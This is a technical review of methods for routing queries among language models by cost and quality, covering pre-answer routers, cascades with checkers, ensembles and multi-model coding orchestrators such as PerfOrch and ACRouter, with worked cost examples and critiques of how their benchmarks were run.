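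The gains on exam-style questions were smaller. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the best router needed 33.6%, and on MMLU it needed 35.4%. Routers trained only on Arena votes did about as well as random choice on both. Adding about 1,500 MMLU questions with known answers, less than 2% of the training data, produced the gain on MMLU. The profiling set evidently needs to contain queries like the ones the router will receive.

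The reported saving of up to 3.66 times is relative to random routing at the same quality, which is below GPT-4's. A router that closes half the gap on MT Bench scores 8.8 out of 10, compared with 9.3 for GPT-4. The matrix factorisation router cost $3.32 per million queries to run, and even the most expensive of the four routers added no more than 0.4% to the cost of GPT-4's answers.

### Choosing a model and an answer length together

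The routers described so far treat each model as having one price and one level of quality on a given query. But a user can ask a model for a shorter answer, which costs less and may be just as good. *R2-Router* (Xue, Lou and colleagues, 2026) chooses the model and a limit on the answer's length together.

In the ten-query example, Large has a utility of 0.44 at λ = 0.2, which is lower than Middle's 0.48. If a limit on length cut Large's cost from 1.0 to 0.35 and its chance of success from 0.8 to 0.75, its utility would rise to 0.8 × 0.75 − 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.53, and the router would choose it.

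To learn how answer quality changes with length, Xue and colleagues collected answers to 30,968 queries from 15 open models at 16 length settings. Fifteen settings imposed limits ranging from 10 to 4,000 tokens, and the last gave no instruction about length but still cut answers off at 4,000. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1. The team chose this judge from four candidates because its scores agreed best with people's ratings of 500 sample answers (correlation 0.82).

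R2-Router predicts quality scores from the query's embedding, using a separate small network for each combination of model and length setting. That gives 15 × 16 = 240 predictions per query. The router picks the combination with the highest utility and adds an instruction such as "use at most 200 tokens" to the query.

In tests against earlier routers, including IRT-Router and CARROT, R2-Router reached an average quality of 0.8 at a fifth to a quarter of their cost. Some of this saving could come from asking for short answers, so Xue and colleagues also told the models under the other routers to be concise. R2-Router then matched the best single model's quality at 25% of that model's cost, while CARROT needed 68% and IRT-Router 70%. The benefit is almost entirely in cost, since the highest quality R2-Router could reach was 0.83, compared with 0.82 for IRT-Router.

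R2-Router also did well on RouterArena, a benchmark that checks responses against stored answers instead of using a language model as judge. It scored 69.7 on code and 76.0 on maths, compared with 62.0 and 67.9 for a version of CARROT.

Xue and colleagues prove that choosing from more combinations can't lower the best available utility. But the proof concerns true utilities, and the router only has estimates. With 240 estimates, the highest is more likely to be an overestimate. The results suggest that the savings outweigh this problem, at least with thousands of training queries.

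Length limits also depend on models staying within them. Large models such as Qwen3-235B kept within 10% of a 10-token limit more than 82% of the time, but models with fewer than 4 billion parameters did so only 3% to 21% of the time. This does little harm because small models are cheap. The 4,000-token maximum is a bigger limitation for hard reasoning queries, which often need longer answers. For reasoning models, Xue and colleagues instead varied the number of thinking tokens allowed. With these models in the pool, R2-Router scored 71.6 on RouterArena, compared with 66.9 for IRT-Router.

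### Using a model's internal activations

An embedding mostly captures what a query is about, so two maths problems can have similar embeddings even if one is far harder. A language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a query, may contain more information about difficulty. They are available before the model writes its first word.

Lugoloobi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained predictors, each a weighted sum of a model's activations, to estimate whether that model would succeed. The predictors worked when tested on maths benchmarks and LiveCodeBench. The difficulty they measured was specific to each model and differed from human judgments.

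A router can't read the activations of models such as GPT-5, because their owners don't give access to them. In *LLM Router*, Varshney and colleagues at NVIDIA instead use the activations of one model to predict the success of others. An open model, which they call the encoder, processes the query but does not answer it. The router takes the activations at the last token, when the encoder has processed the whole query, and compresses them to a shorter list of numbers. A small network then uses these numbers to estimate every model's chance of success at once.

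The activations come from a single layer, one of the encoder's many stages of computation. Varshney's team picked the layer that most clearly separates queries a model got right from those it got wrong. The team trained the networks on 85% of the queries in each of three outcome matrices and tested them on the rest. Two of the matrices came from Li and colleagues' data, and the team collected the third from nine newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

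| Pool | Best single model | Gain with activations | Gain with best text-based router | Gain with nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 leading models of 2025 | 65.4% | +10.9 points | +8.3 points | +5.8 points |
| 20 small models | 71.2% | +4.2 points | +2.8 points | +2.5 points |
| 9 newer models of mixed size | 82.2% | +1.2 points | +1.1 points | −1.9 points |

In the first pool, the router closed 45.6% of the gap between the best single model and the oracle, and it cost 74% less than always using the most expensive model. In the third pool, it beat the best text-based router by 0.1 percentage points, or about two of the roughly 2,200 test queries. It cost 29% less than always using the most expensive model there, compared with 16% less for the text-based router.

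The choice of encoder strongly affects how well a router predicts success. The researchers measured how often a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a query the model gets right than to one it gets wrong, where guessing would score 50%. In the first pool, the best text-based router averaged 80.4%. A simple classifier averaged 85.0% using activations from Qwen3.5-122B but only 80.5% using those from GPT-OSS-120B, an encoder of similar size, so activations don't automatically beat embeddings. Qwen's activations even predicted GPT-OSS-120B's success better than GPT-OSS-120B's own activations did.

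Running the encoder added less than 1% to both cost and response time in the first pool, because reading a query takes much less computation than writing an answer. Smaller encoders may also be enough. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) reports that simple classifiers can compete with more complex routers when they use activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model. The query only has to pass through the first 21 layers. *Scout Before You Route* (2026) extends the approach to cost by using a small model's activations to predict the number of tokens as well as the chance of success.

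### Retrieving queries of similar difficulty

A router can also use a written description of a query's difficulty. In *VDAR-Router*, Tang, Hung and colleagues (2026) have a language model describe what each query demands before the router looks for similar queries. Their example is two requests to build a website, one for a simple personal page and the other for a site with complex functions. The wording is similar, but a cheap model might manage only the first.

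The language model writes a short analysis of the query covering seven abilities, including reasoning, coding and knowledge. The router embeds this analysis instead of the query and finds the 30 profiling queries with the most similar analyses. It then works like a nearest-neighbour router, averaging each model's past accuracy and cost on those queries and applying the utility rule. Its only training step is writing an analysis for every profiling query.

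Tang and colleagues drew about 10,000 queries from Hu and colleagues' outcome matrix and about 12,700 from Li and colleagues', and used 80% of each set for profiling. They compared the routers by reward, which is the utility rule applied to actual results and multiplied by 100. With a weight of 0.2 on cost, VDAR-Router's reward on the first set was 48.6, and the best competing router's was 42.2. On the second set, the figures were 42.6 and 41.1.

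VDAR-Router earns a higher reward but is slightly less accurate than the largest model alone. On the first set, it answered 75.0% of queries correctly, while the largest model answered 77.2% and cost 1.8 times as much. On the second, VDAR-Router scored 56.2% and the largest model 57.2%, but VDAR-Router cost about a quarter as much.

The competing routers were also at a disadvantage. Their accuracy and cost stayed the same when Tang and colleagues doubled the weight on cost, so they were not adapting to the goal they were judged on. On the first set, IRT-Router's results were identical to the smallest model's, which suggests that it sent every query to that model. A fairer test keeps the rest of VDAR-Router the same and retrieves by the query's own embedding. This lowers the reward from 48.6 to 42.4 on the first set and from 42.6 to 40.0 on the second, so the analyses seem to help.

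In one case, the query was for a formula for a sum of binomial coefficients. The router found problems with similar symbols when it searched by the query itself, and it chose Qwen3-235B, which answered wrongly. When it searched by difficulty instead, it found problems that needed similar reasoning and chose GLM-4.6, which answered correctly.

With a 2-billion-parameter model writing the analysis, routing took 1.46 seconds per query, nearly all of it spent on that step. R2-Router needed less than 0.4 seconds. The delay hardly matters for a reasoning problem that takes minutes, but for a short coding question it could be longer than the wait for the answer.

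## When does it pay to try a cheap model first and escalate?

A cascade tries a cheap model first and has a checker judge the answer, whereas a pre-answer router has to predict whether the cheap model will succeed. If the checker rejects the answer, a stronger model answers the query, and that answer is checked in turn. The last model's answer normally goes to the user unchecked. The checker can be a program, another language model, or the model that wrote the answer.

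### Two early cascades

*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) describes the best-known early cascade. It checks each answer with DistilBERT, a small language model that is far cheaper to run than the models it checks. The team trained DistilBERT on pairs of queries and answers, labelled right or wrong, to score new answers from 0 to 1. If the score is above a threshold, the cascade stops and returns the answer. An optimiser uses past results to choose the models, a threshold for each, and a single order for all queries, aiming for the highest accuracy within a budget.

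In the journal version, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2024) describe a cascade that classified financial news headlines from the HEADLINES dataset. It tried a small model, GPT-J, on every query. About 34% of the queries went on to a second model and 17% reached GPT-4. The cascade matched GPT-4's accuracy at a fifth of the cost.

The largest saving they report at matched accuracy is 98%. A cascade can save that much only if its cheapest model costs less than a fiftieth as much as the model it replaces, and if most queries are easy. Both conditions held on HEADLINES with a newer pool of models, whose input prices differed by a factor of 200. Llama 3 70B gave the same answer as the far more expensive GPT-4 Turbo on 87% of queries. On another 5%, Llama 3 70B was right and GPT-4 Turbo was wrong.

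AutoMix (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) needs no trained checker. The small model answers a question about a passage, then checks its answer against the passage several times. The share of checks that judge the answer correct becomes the confidence score. In one example, Llama 2 13B answered that the emperor Shen Nong first drank tea in 1990, then rejected its answer because the passage did not mention this.

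These verdicts are noisy, so AutoMix adds a router that learns how much weight to give them from as few as 50 examples. The router can also leave a query with the cheap model if no model is likely to solve it, since escalating would waste money. AutoMix cut costs by more than half for comparable performance on five datasets. But all five datasets supplied a text or conversation to check the answer against, and most coding and maths queries don't come with one.

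### The ten-query example

With a perfect checker, a cascade from Small to Middle to Large handles the ten-query example like this:

| Model | Queries it receives | Answers accepted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 to 10 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7, 10 | 10 cents |
| Middle | 3, 5, 8, 9 | 3, 8, 9 | 16 cents |
| Large | 5 | 5 | 10 cents |

All ten answers are right, and together they cost 36 cents. The oracle gets the same result for 28 cents. The 8-cent difference is the cost of five failed attempts, four by Small and one by Middle.

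If the checker wrongly accepts Small's answers to queries 8 and 9, neither query reaches Middle, and the cascade answers 8 of the 10 queries correctly for 28 cents. The checker's mistakes lower the cost, so a low cost is not evidence that a cascade works well.

### The break-even point

With only Small and Large, every query costs 1 cent for Small's attempt. If the checker rejects a share f of Small's answers, Large's attempts add an average of 10f cents. Always using Large costs 10 cents, so the cascade saves money only if

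1 + 10f < 10, which means f < 0.9.

A perfect checker rejects four of Small's ten answers, so f = 0.4 and the average cost is 5 cents per query. The cascade answers every query correctly except query 9, which Large also fails, for a total of 50 cents. The rule that sent coding to Large and maths to Middle had the same accuracy but cost 70 cents.

Checking has a cost too. If the cheap model costs c₁, the check k and the strong model c₂, the condition becomes

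f < 1 − (c₁ + k) / c₂.

This rule applies only to two models. Elbakoury and colleagues give an example with three models that cost 1, 2 and 100. The first model's answers pass the check only 10% of the time, while the two-model rule would require 50% for it to be worth trying before the second. Yet removing the first model raises the average cost from 12.8 to 22, because the second model's answers to that 10% of queries fail its check, and those queries go on to the most expensive model. The only safe test for a longer cascade is to compare the total cost with and without each model.

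Accuracy also needs care, because the strong model receives only the queries on which the checker rejected the cheap model's answer:

accuracy = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share rejected × strong model's accuracy on rejected queries).

Large answers 80% of all queries correctly, but only three of the four (75%) that Small gets wrong. The cascade's accuracy is therefore 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 90%. Using Large's overall accuracy of 80% instead of 75% would overstate it as 92%.

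Elbakoury's team measured the same effect with a cascade from GPT-6 Luna to the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol on 1,319 questions from GSM8K. A second call to Luna rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The cascade scored 97.95%, one question better than Sol alone at 97.88%, and Sol alone cost 2.19 times as much. That ratio would have been 2.70 without the cost of the confidence checks. Sol answered 94.1% of the questions passed to it correctly, so assuming its usual accuracy on those questions would have overstated the cascade's score by about a point. GSM8K is easy for both models, so the saving may be smaller on harder questions.

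When a checker gives a probability instead of a verdict, the cascade can use the utility rule from the previous section. By the time it decides whether to escalate, it has already paid for the cheap answer, so it should escalate if

strong model's chance − chance that the current answer is right > λ / (1 − λ) × c(strong).

At λ = 0.2, Large is worth calling only if it raises the chance of success by more than 25 percentage points. If a check has shown that Small's answer is wrong, Large's chance of solving the query must be above 25%.

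### Comparing the checkers

A model's stated confidence is the cheapest check on its answer, but Moslem and Kelleher report that it matches correctness poorly, whether the model gives it with the answer or in a follow-up. The probabilities the model assigned to its own words are more reliable, and they add no cost where the provider reveals them. Small classifiers trained on an open model's activations are also more reliable than stated confidence.

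Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, tested nine confidence scores, most of them based on word probabilities, with a pool of eight models. For each budget, Bouchard used a search to choose the models and thresholds on half of the queries, then measured accuracy on the other half. On five benchmarks, cascades of up to two models scored an average of 2.1 to 8.2 points higher than the best single model the same budget would buy. Some of that gain comes from using more of the budget rather than from good checking: when the budget falls between two models' prices, a buyer limited to one model has to take the cheaper one, while a cascade can spend the difference. The averages also don't show that a cascade beats the most accurate model in the pool.

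Allowing more than two models did not raise average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and never raised it by more than 0.43 points. Bouchard's explanation is that a low confidence score can occur either because the current model made a mistake that another would avoid or because the query is hard for every model. Escalating helps much less in the second case.

To test this, Bouchard simulated confidence scores that ranked a right answer above a wrong one 90% of the time. Real scores did so 63% to 80% of the time. When the simulated scores reflected only the current model's mistakes, adding a third model raised results by 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks. When they also reflected how hard the query was for the other models, the gain disappeared, although the scores were just as accurate. On LiveCodeBench, a third model didn't help in either case. Middle was useful in the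 ten-query example because the checker was perfect and Middle could solve query 9, which Large could not.

Another check is to ask the cheap model several times and accept the answer if most attempts agree. This works when the answer is a number or a multiple-choice letter, but two correct programs may look different. A model can also repeat the same mistake. The extra attempts cost money, which is why Bouchard left this method out. Five answers from Small would cost 5 cents, so a cascade to Large would save money only while f was below 0.5.

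A judging model can assess any kind of answer, but it may cost as much as answering. Elbakoury and colleagues consider a hypothetical three-tier service where 90% of queries stop at the small model. Always using the top model costs 9.8 times as much as the cascade if a simple program does each check for $0.00003, but only 1.9 times as much if a mid-priced model does each check for $0.006.

A program that checks for a specific, objective property can be far more reliable than a model's confidence rating. Elbakoury's team compared the two, using a program that checked answers against the source text. Of the answers the model rated 90 or above, 80.6% were wrong. The program accepted only 26.6% of first answers, but none of those was wrong. The models were small, and the scoring may have counted some correct answers as wrong because they lacked a required marker, so the gap between the two methods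 could be smaller elsewhere.

In the same tests, a cascade that used the program scored 77.0%, compared with 67.2% for the best single model, and cost about 12% more. A cascade can therefore be worth using for accuracy even when it doesn't save money.

An objective check can still test the wrong thing. If a model extracts an account number from an invoice, a program that checks only the number's format will accept an invented one.

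### Why coding suits cascades

Code can be run against a set of tests, which show within seconds whether it passes. The result doesn't depend on how confident the model sounds, and a failure message shows the next model what went wrong. An open question, such as whether a business plan is sound, has no comparable check, so the cascade has to rely on a judging model or a confidence score.

Hudes (2026), in *Escalate on Failure*, used tests to control a cascade on Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages. The cascade uses a single model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which tries each exercise up to four times without extended reasoning, then up to four times with it. The model receives the test output after each failure and stops as soon as the tests pass.

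In the comparison run, the same model had ten tries without extended reasoning and solved 205 exercises. It solved 196 in the first three tries and nine in the other seven, so repeating the same approach helped little after the third. The 14 runs with escalation, which included variations on the schedule, solved 215 to 222. In two of these runs, a second model made the last two tries. Each solved 219, so most of the gain came from switching modes.

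Hudes used each exercise's own tests both to decide when to stop and to judge whether the exercise was solved, so no accepted answer could later be scored as wrong. With less complete tests, some wrong programs would pass. Hudes also tuned the schedule on the same exercises and ran the comparison only once.

Many coding queries arrive without tests. Moslem and Kelleher describe a cascade in which each model writes both programs and tests, and the cascade scores the programs by how many tests they pass. If the best score is too low, the cascade passes the query to a larger model. This can fail when a model misunderstands the task, because its tests may reflect the same misunderstanding.

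A code editor can also escalate when the programmer rejects a suggestion. *Balancing Latency and Accuracy of Code Completion via Local-Cloud Model Cascading* (2026) describes a system in which a small model on the programmer's computer suggests the next line. After a rejection, a larger model on a remote server tries, using the rejected line to search for relevant code. This check adds no fees, but the programmer has to read the bad suggestion.

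### Choosing where to start

A cascade with a fixed order wastes money on queries that the cheap model is very unlikely to solve. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) combines routing and cascading in a method called cascade routing, which can start with any model. After each answer, it updates its estimates and either stops or picks another model, skipping some if that looks better.

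Suppose one model has answered at a cost of 1, and its estimated quality is now 0.3. Adding a second model would cost 2 more and raise the estimate to 0.6. The method scores each option as quality − λ × total cost, where λ is again the weight on cost. With λ = 0.1, stopping scores 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and continuing scores 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so the method runs the second model. With λ = 1, the scores are −0.7 and −2.4, so it stops.

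Cascade routing improved performance by up to 8% on Hu and colleagues' benchmark and by 14% on SWE-Bench. Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that these gains depend mainly on accurate estimates of quality. A cascade that checks answers poorly gains little, even when its models differ greatly in size.

### What escalation costs in delay

A cascade can reduce the average wait and still make the slowest answers slower. Suppose Small takes 5 seconds, Large takes 30, and 40% of queries escalate (f = 0.4). Ignoring the time for the check, the average wait is 5 + 0.4 × 30 = 17 seconds, but the escalated queries take 35 seconds.

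In Hudes's results, escalation was slower than never using extended reasoning but much faster than always using it. Without extended reasoning, the model took a median of 10.3 seconds to reach a passing solution, and the full run took 2 hours and 7 minutes. With escalation, the median was 10.9 to 14.8 seconds, and the runs took between 2 hours 17 minutes and 5 hours. With reasoning switched on for every exercise, the median was 2.5 minutes and the run took more than 14 hours, although the model had only two tries per exercise.

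### Triage: a first guess with a fallback

*TRIAGE* (Madeyski, 2026) proposes a system for software tasks that combines a pre-answer router with a check. Its light, standard and heavy tiers might be Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The router picks a tier based on the quality of the code that the task will change. One possible measure is CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 based on more than 25 factors, such as complexity, duplication and file size. A simple rule might send a task to the light tier if the code scores at least 9. When a task involves several files, the router uses the lowest score.

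In a study by Borg and colleagues, medium-sized models broke programs 15% to 30% less often when reorganising clean code than when reorganising messy code. Code quality made no significant difference to how often Claude Code, a stronger coding system, broke programs. A cheaper model may therefore be enough for clean code, while messy code may need an expensive one.

After the chosen model finishes, automatic checks such as tests run on its work. If they fail, the task goes straight to the heavy tier. Let r be the share of tasks sent to a tier, f the share of those that fail, and c the cost per task, with L, S and H for light, standard and heavy. The average saving per task, compared with always using the heavy tier, is

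r_L(c_H − c_L) + r_S(c_H − c_S) − (r_L f_L + r_S f_S)c_H.

The first two terms are what the system would save if every task passed. The last is the cost of repeating failed tasks on the heavy tier. Suppose the light, standard and heavy tiers cost 1, 4 and 10 cents per task. Half of the tasks go to the light tier and 20% of them fail, while 30% go to the standard tier and 10% of them fail. The saving is 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 6 − (0.1 + 0.03) × 10 = 5 cents per task, or half the cost of using the heavy tier for everything. The formula leaves out the cost of running the checks.

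With only the light and heavy tiers, the condition is the same as for any two-model cascade, which is that the light tier's pass rate must exceed the cost ratio c_L / c_H. Madeyski puts this threshold at 20% for Haiku and Opus at the prices of the time. Meeting this condition would not show that code quality is useful for choosing a tier. If Haiku passed 60% of tasks whether the code was clean or messy, trying it first on every task would save just as much as routing by code quality.

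Madeyski has published a design but no experimental results. The planned evaluation would run all three tiers three times on 300 SWE-bench tasks, after a 50-task pilot. It would take the files to be changed from the known solutions, whereas a working system would have to infer them from the task description.

### Calling several models and combining their answers

An ensemble sends a query to several models at once and combines their answers. This avoids the delay of a cascade, but the user pays for every answer. LLM-Blender, an early example, compares the answers in pairs to rank them, then has another model merge the best ones.

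Majority voting works badly in the ten-query example because it discards correct answers that only one model gives, and those answers are what make a varied pool valuable. At least two models are right on only seven queries, so a majority vote gets 7 of 10 right for 150 cents, while Large alone gets 8 right for 100 cents.

*Ensemble Routing for Prompt-Adaptive Cost-Aware LLM Inference* (Urso, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) varies the number of models by query. Its system, PISA-E, estimates each model's chance of success and ranks the models by utility. It then considers the top one, three, five and so on, up to eleven. For each group, it calculates the chance that more than half of the models are right, assuming their errors are independent, and weighs that against the total cost. The chosen models answer in parallel, and PISA-E returns the answer most similar in meaning to the others, giving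 more weight to models with higher estimated chances of success.

When tuned for quality alone, PISA-E averaged 75.3% across four benchmarks if the test queries resembled the profiling set, and 63.2% on unfamiliar types of task. These scores were 2.1 and 2.9 points above the best competing ensembles. On the familiar tasks, PISA-E called 6.4 models per query and cost 2.8 cents, compared with 1.3 cents for the best competitor. A cheaper setting scored 73.8% for 0.84 cents, so it scored higher and cost less than that competitor.

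The extra models bring small gains at a high price. A setting that used one model for 84% of the familiar queries scored 70.8% for 0.13 cents, so the last 4.5 points cost about 21 times as much. An oracle that picked one model per query would have scored 91.8% for 0.73 cents. Urso and colleagues got a better balance of accuracy and cost on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks in Hu and colleagues' benchmark by limiting their system to one model per query.

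## How are coding tasks divided among several models?

An orchestrator divides a task among several models, whereas an ensemble has them all do the same work. Programming suits orchestration because it has separate stages, such as writing a program, repairing it and making it faster, and the best model for one stage may not be the best for the next. Other systems start with one model and monitor its work to decide whether to switch to another.

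### Writing code and repairing it

Chen, Qi and colleagues tested three models on two tasks before building the orchestrator PerfOrch (*Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation*, 2025, revised 2026). The models had to write programs for the 164 problems in HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval in five programming languages, and repair faulty solutions to the same problems.

| Model | Writing Python | Repairing Python | Writing Rust | Repairing Rust |
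|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.5% | 97.6% | 79.3% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o | 95.1% | 88.4% | 69.5% | 65.9% |
| Grok 3 | 93.3% | 90.2% | 83.5% | 70.7% |

Of GPT-4o, Claude and Grok, GPT-4o was the best at writing Python and the worst at repairing it. It led in writing by only one problem, but it repaired 15 fewer programs than Claude. The differences were larger in Rust, where Grok was best at writing and Claude was best at repairing.

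Pairing the model that wrote code best with the one that repaired it best helped a little. In Python, GPT-4o and Claude together solved 161 of the 164 problems, while Claude solved 160 when it did both jobs. In Rust, Grok and Claude together solved 141, while Grok alone solved 138. Also choosing models by problem category raised the Rust total to 145. But Chen and colleagues chose the models by their scores on the test problems, so these small gains are probably overstated.

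### How PerfOrch works

PerfOrch adds Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 72B to the pool, bringing it to five models. It stores each model's success rates at writing and repairing code for every combination of language and problem category. The ten categories include arrays, sorting and number theory, and a problem can belong to several. Three of the models label each new problem, and PerfOrch keeps a label if at least two of them agree on it.

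When a problem has several categories, PerfOrch multiplies each model's success rates in them. For a Java problem that involves both arrays and maths, Gemini has the highest success rate at writing code for arrays, 93.5%, but only 85.5% for maths, for a product of 0.80. Grok scores 92.2% and 93.4%, for a product of 0.86, so Grok writes the first program. The same calculation with repair rates ranks Claude first and Grok fourth.

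The work then goes through these steps:

1. The top-ranked writer produces a program, and PerfOrch runs it against a set of tests.
2. If the program fails, the top-ranked repairer tries to fix it. If that version fails too, the next repairer starts again from the original faulty program, and so on through all five.
3. If no repair works, the second-ranked writer starts from scratch, and the repairers work on its program.
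4. Once a program passes, PerfOrch asks models to make it faster or to reduce its memory use, again in ranked order. When the aim is speed, it keeps the first version that still passes and runs more than 1.2% faster.

A second model can help because models tend to repeat their own mistakes. One C++ problem was to count the shifts needed to restore a string of letters. Grok's program used a formula that didn't depend on the letters, and its attempted repair used the same formula. Claude replaced the formula with a loop that compared the letters, and the program passed. Changing models doesn't help when they all make the same mistake. The only Python problem in HumanEval-X that PerfOrch failed to solve has an unusual rule for adding up the digits of negative numbers, and all five models misread it.

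The final step sped up the solutions to about 75% of the solved problems, and the average speed-up was 1.18 times. A few gains were far larger. One program took 22 seconds because it checked every possible group of three numbers. Grok replaced the search with a count of remainders, which cut the time to 0.14 seconds.

### Which tests decide the score

Chen and colleagues evaluated PerfOrch on 4,640 problems from four benchmarks. HumanEval-X and the contest problems in EffiBench-X each cover five languages. BigCodeBench, which tests the use of software libraries, and APPS, a set of contest and interview problems, cover only Python. PerfOrch solved the most problems in each of the twelve combinations of benchmark and language. Its lead over the strongest competitor averaged 8.19 percentage points and ranged from 1.22 to 18.50.

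But PerfOrch had a large advantage because it decided when to stop by running every program against the same full set of benchmark tests that produced its final score. It never showed the models the tests, but it could always check whether a program would count as correct. With five models writing programs and five repairs for each, it could try up to 30 programs on a problem, and the problem counted as solved if any one of them passed.

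The competing methods had fewer chances or less information. Each model working alone wrote one program. PerfCodeGen, which uses one model for every stage, could repair its program once, so it had two chances to pass. MapCoder and CodeSIM, which give one model several roles, could try more often, but they checked their programs only against the sample tests in the problem statement. They could therefore stop at a program that failed the full tests.

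Another of the team's experiments varied how many models PerfOrch could try at each stage. This allows a fairer comparison, because with one model per stage, PerfOrch gets one program and one repair, the same as PerfCodeGen.

| Setting | PerfOrch, five models per stage | PerfOrch, one model per stage | Best PerfCodeGen result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-X, Rust | 91.5% | about 85% | 84.2% |
| EffiBench-X, Java | 99.4% | about 96% | 92.9% |
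| EffiBench-X, C++ | 96.1% | about 92% | 91.4% |

With equal attempts, PerfOrch's lead falls from 7 points to about 1 in the first setting, from 6.5 to about 3 in the second, and from 5 to less than 1 in the third. Using different models for writing and repairing seems to help, but more than half of the lead in these settings came from extra attempts. PerfOrch might do slightly better in a fully equal comparison, because PerfCodeGen shows its model a failing test and PerfOrch does not. The experiment didn't include BigCodeBench or APPS, where PerfOrch had its largest leads.

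The rankings can't explain PerfOrch's high scores either. PerfOrch tries all five models at both stages before it gives up, so any order would produce the same 30 programs and solve the same problems, apart from small random differences in the models' output. A good order only helps PerfOrch find a working program sooner. PerfOrch used between 7% and 40% as many output tokens as a search that ran every combination. Some of that saving comes from stopping at the first success, which the full search did not do.

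PerfOrch uses many tokens on hard problems. On BigCodeBench, it failed on 223 of 1,140 problems, and these accounted for about three-quarters of all the output tokens.

PerfOrch's scores are still relevant to a programmer who already has good tests, for example when rewriting old software that must keep behaving the same way, because they measure how often the system can produce a program that passes. They don't measure how often the system would write a correct program without those tests. When tests are incomplete, making 30 attempts gives a wrong program more chances to pass.

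PerfOrch's average lead also fell, to about 2.5 points, when Chen and colleagues replaced all five models with later versions, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. PerfOrch tied with the strongest competitor in six of the twelve settings, mostly because both solved nearly every problem. It still led by 11.0 points on BigCodeBench and 8.7 on APPS.

PerfOrch takes its rankings from HumanEval-X, whose problems are public and may have been in the models' training data. Its categories also fit larger projects poorly. In samples of database, interface and web-service tasks from real software, 60% to 67% of the tasks fell outside all ten categories.

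### Learning from one task to the next

*Agent-as-a-Router* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents ACRouter, a router for coding tasks. ACRouter gives each whole task to one of eight models and uses the result to improve its later choices.

The design came from an experiment on what limits a language model that acts as a router. Zhou and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose a model for each task from short descriptions of the eight. The chosen models scored an average of 41.4%. Telling Sonnet the task type made no real difference, at 41.2%, but adding each model's past average for each task type raised the score to 47.7%. Always picking the model with the best past average for the task type, from a simple table, did almost as well, at 47.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest coding average of the eight but was the worst router, scoring 39.3% compared with 38.8% for choosing at random.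 Knowing how the models have performed therefore seems to matter more than reasoning well about the task.

ACRouter has three parts that collect and use this kind of knowledge:

- **The orchestrator** picks the model, so it does the job of an ordinary router. It combines fixed rules with the vote of a small language model trained on past results. It considers the best model for the task type and the ten most similar tasks in memory.
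- **The verifier** scores the chosen model's answer from 0 to 1. It can check that the code is valid, run it, and try any tests included in the request. Unlike PerfOrch, it doesn't use the tests that produce the final score.
- **The memory** stores each task's embedding with the chosen model, the verifier's score and the cost. It holds up to 20,000 tasks and then drops the oldest.

To test it, Zhou and colleagues built CodeRouterBench, which records how each of eight models performed on about 10,000 coding tasks. Nine familiar types of task, such as fixing bugs and writing tests, are split into 7,080 tasks for profiling and 2,919 for testing. A tenth type, used only for testing, consists of agentic tasks, in which a model works through a real software project over many steps.

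### Cumulative regret

A router that learns may choose badly at first and improve later, and a single average hides this. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report cumulative regret, a running total of how much worse the router's choices were than the best available ones. Each answer earns a reward:

reward = score − 0.1 × cost in dollars.

For each task, the regret is the highest reward any model would have earned minus the reward of the model the router chose. Cumulative regret adds this up over all tasks so far:

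cumulative regret = Σ (best available reward − reward of the chosen model).

In the ten-query example, the oracle gets 10 right for 28 cents, so its reward is 10 − 0.028 = 9.97. Always using Large gets 8 right for a dollar, so its reward is 7.90 and its regret is 2.07. The rule that splits coding from maths has a reward of 8.93 and a regret of 1.04. If a router is learning, its regret rises more slowly as it handles more tasks.

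With these weights, cost hardly affects regret on short tasks. ACRouter's final regret on the familiar tasks was 205.5, of which about 204.9 came from lower scores. The final regret therefore gives little information beyond the average score.

### How ACRouter performed

| Policy | Familiar tasks | Cost | Agentic tasks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 57.00% | $6.95 | 75.89% | $32.71 |
| ACRouter | 49.98% | $13.21 | 62.50% | $52.97 |
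| Best model per task type | 47.50% | $12.89 | – | – |
| Simple text classifier | 47.26% | $7.54 | 19.64% | $16.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 43.83% | $34.02 | 57.14% | $89.28 |
| Random choice | 38.75% | $15.64 | 31.25% | $36.76 |
| GPT-5.4 alone, later run | – | – | 75.00% | $41.04 |

On the familiar tasks, ACRouter beat Opus by 6 points at less than half the cost. Opus was the best single model on those tasks, so this is good evidence for routing. The evidence for ACRouter's more complicated design is weaker, because the table of best models per task type came within 2.5 points of ACRouter's score and the simple classifier came within 3.

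Missing data may also explain much of ACRouter's lead over the table. The table sent algorithm design and bug fixing to GLM-5, which had scored highest on both in profiling. But about 14.5% of GLM-5's answers were missing, and the test counted them as wrong. Its algorithm design score fell from 47.2% in profiling to 26.5% in the test. Sending algorithm design to Qwen3.5-Plus and bug fixing to Opus would have raised the table's score to about 50%, level with ACRouter. Nobody could have known this in advance, and ACRouter has a real advantage in being able to learn from such failures as they happen, but a simpler system could also detect that a model has stopped answering.

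The evidence for the memory is mixed too. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave a memory of past results to seven of the eight models, each acting as a router. MiniMax-M2.7's score rose from 42.1% to 45.3%, but GPT-5.4's fell from 45.9% to 41.0%.

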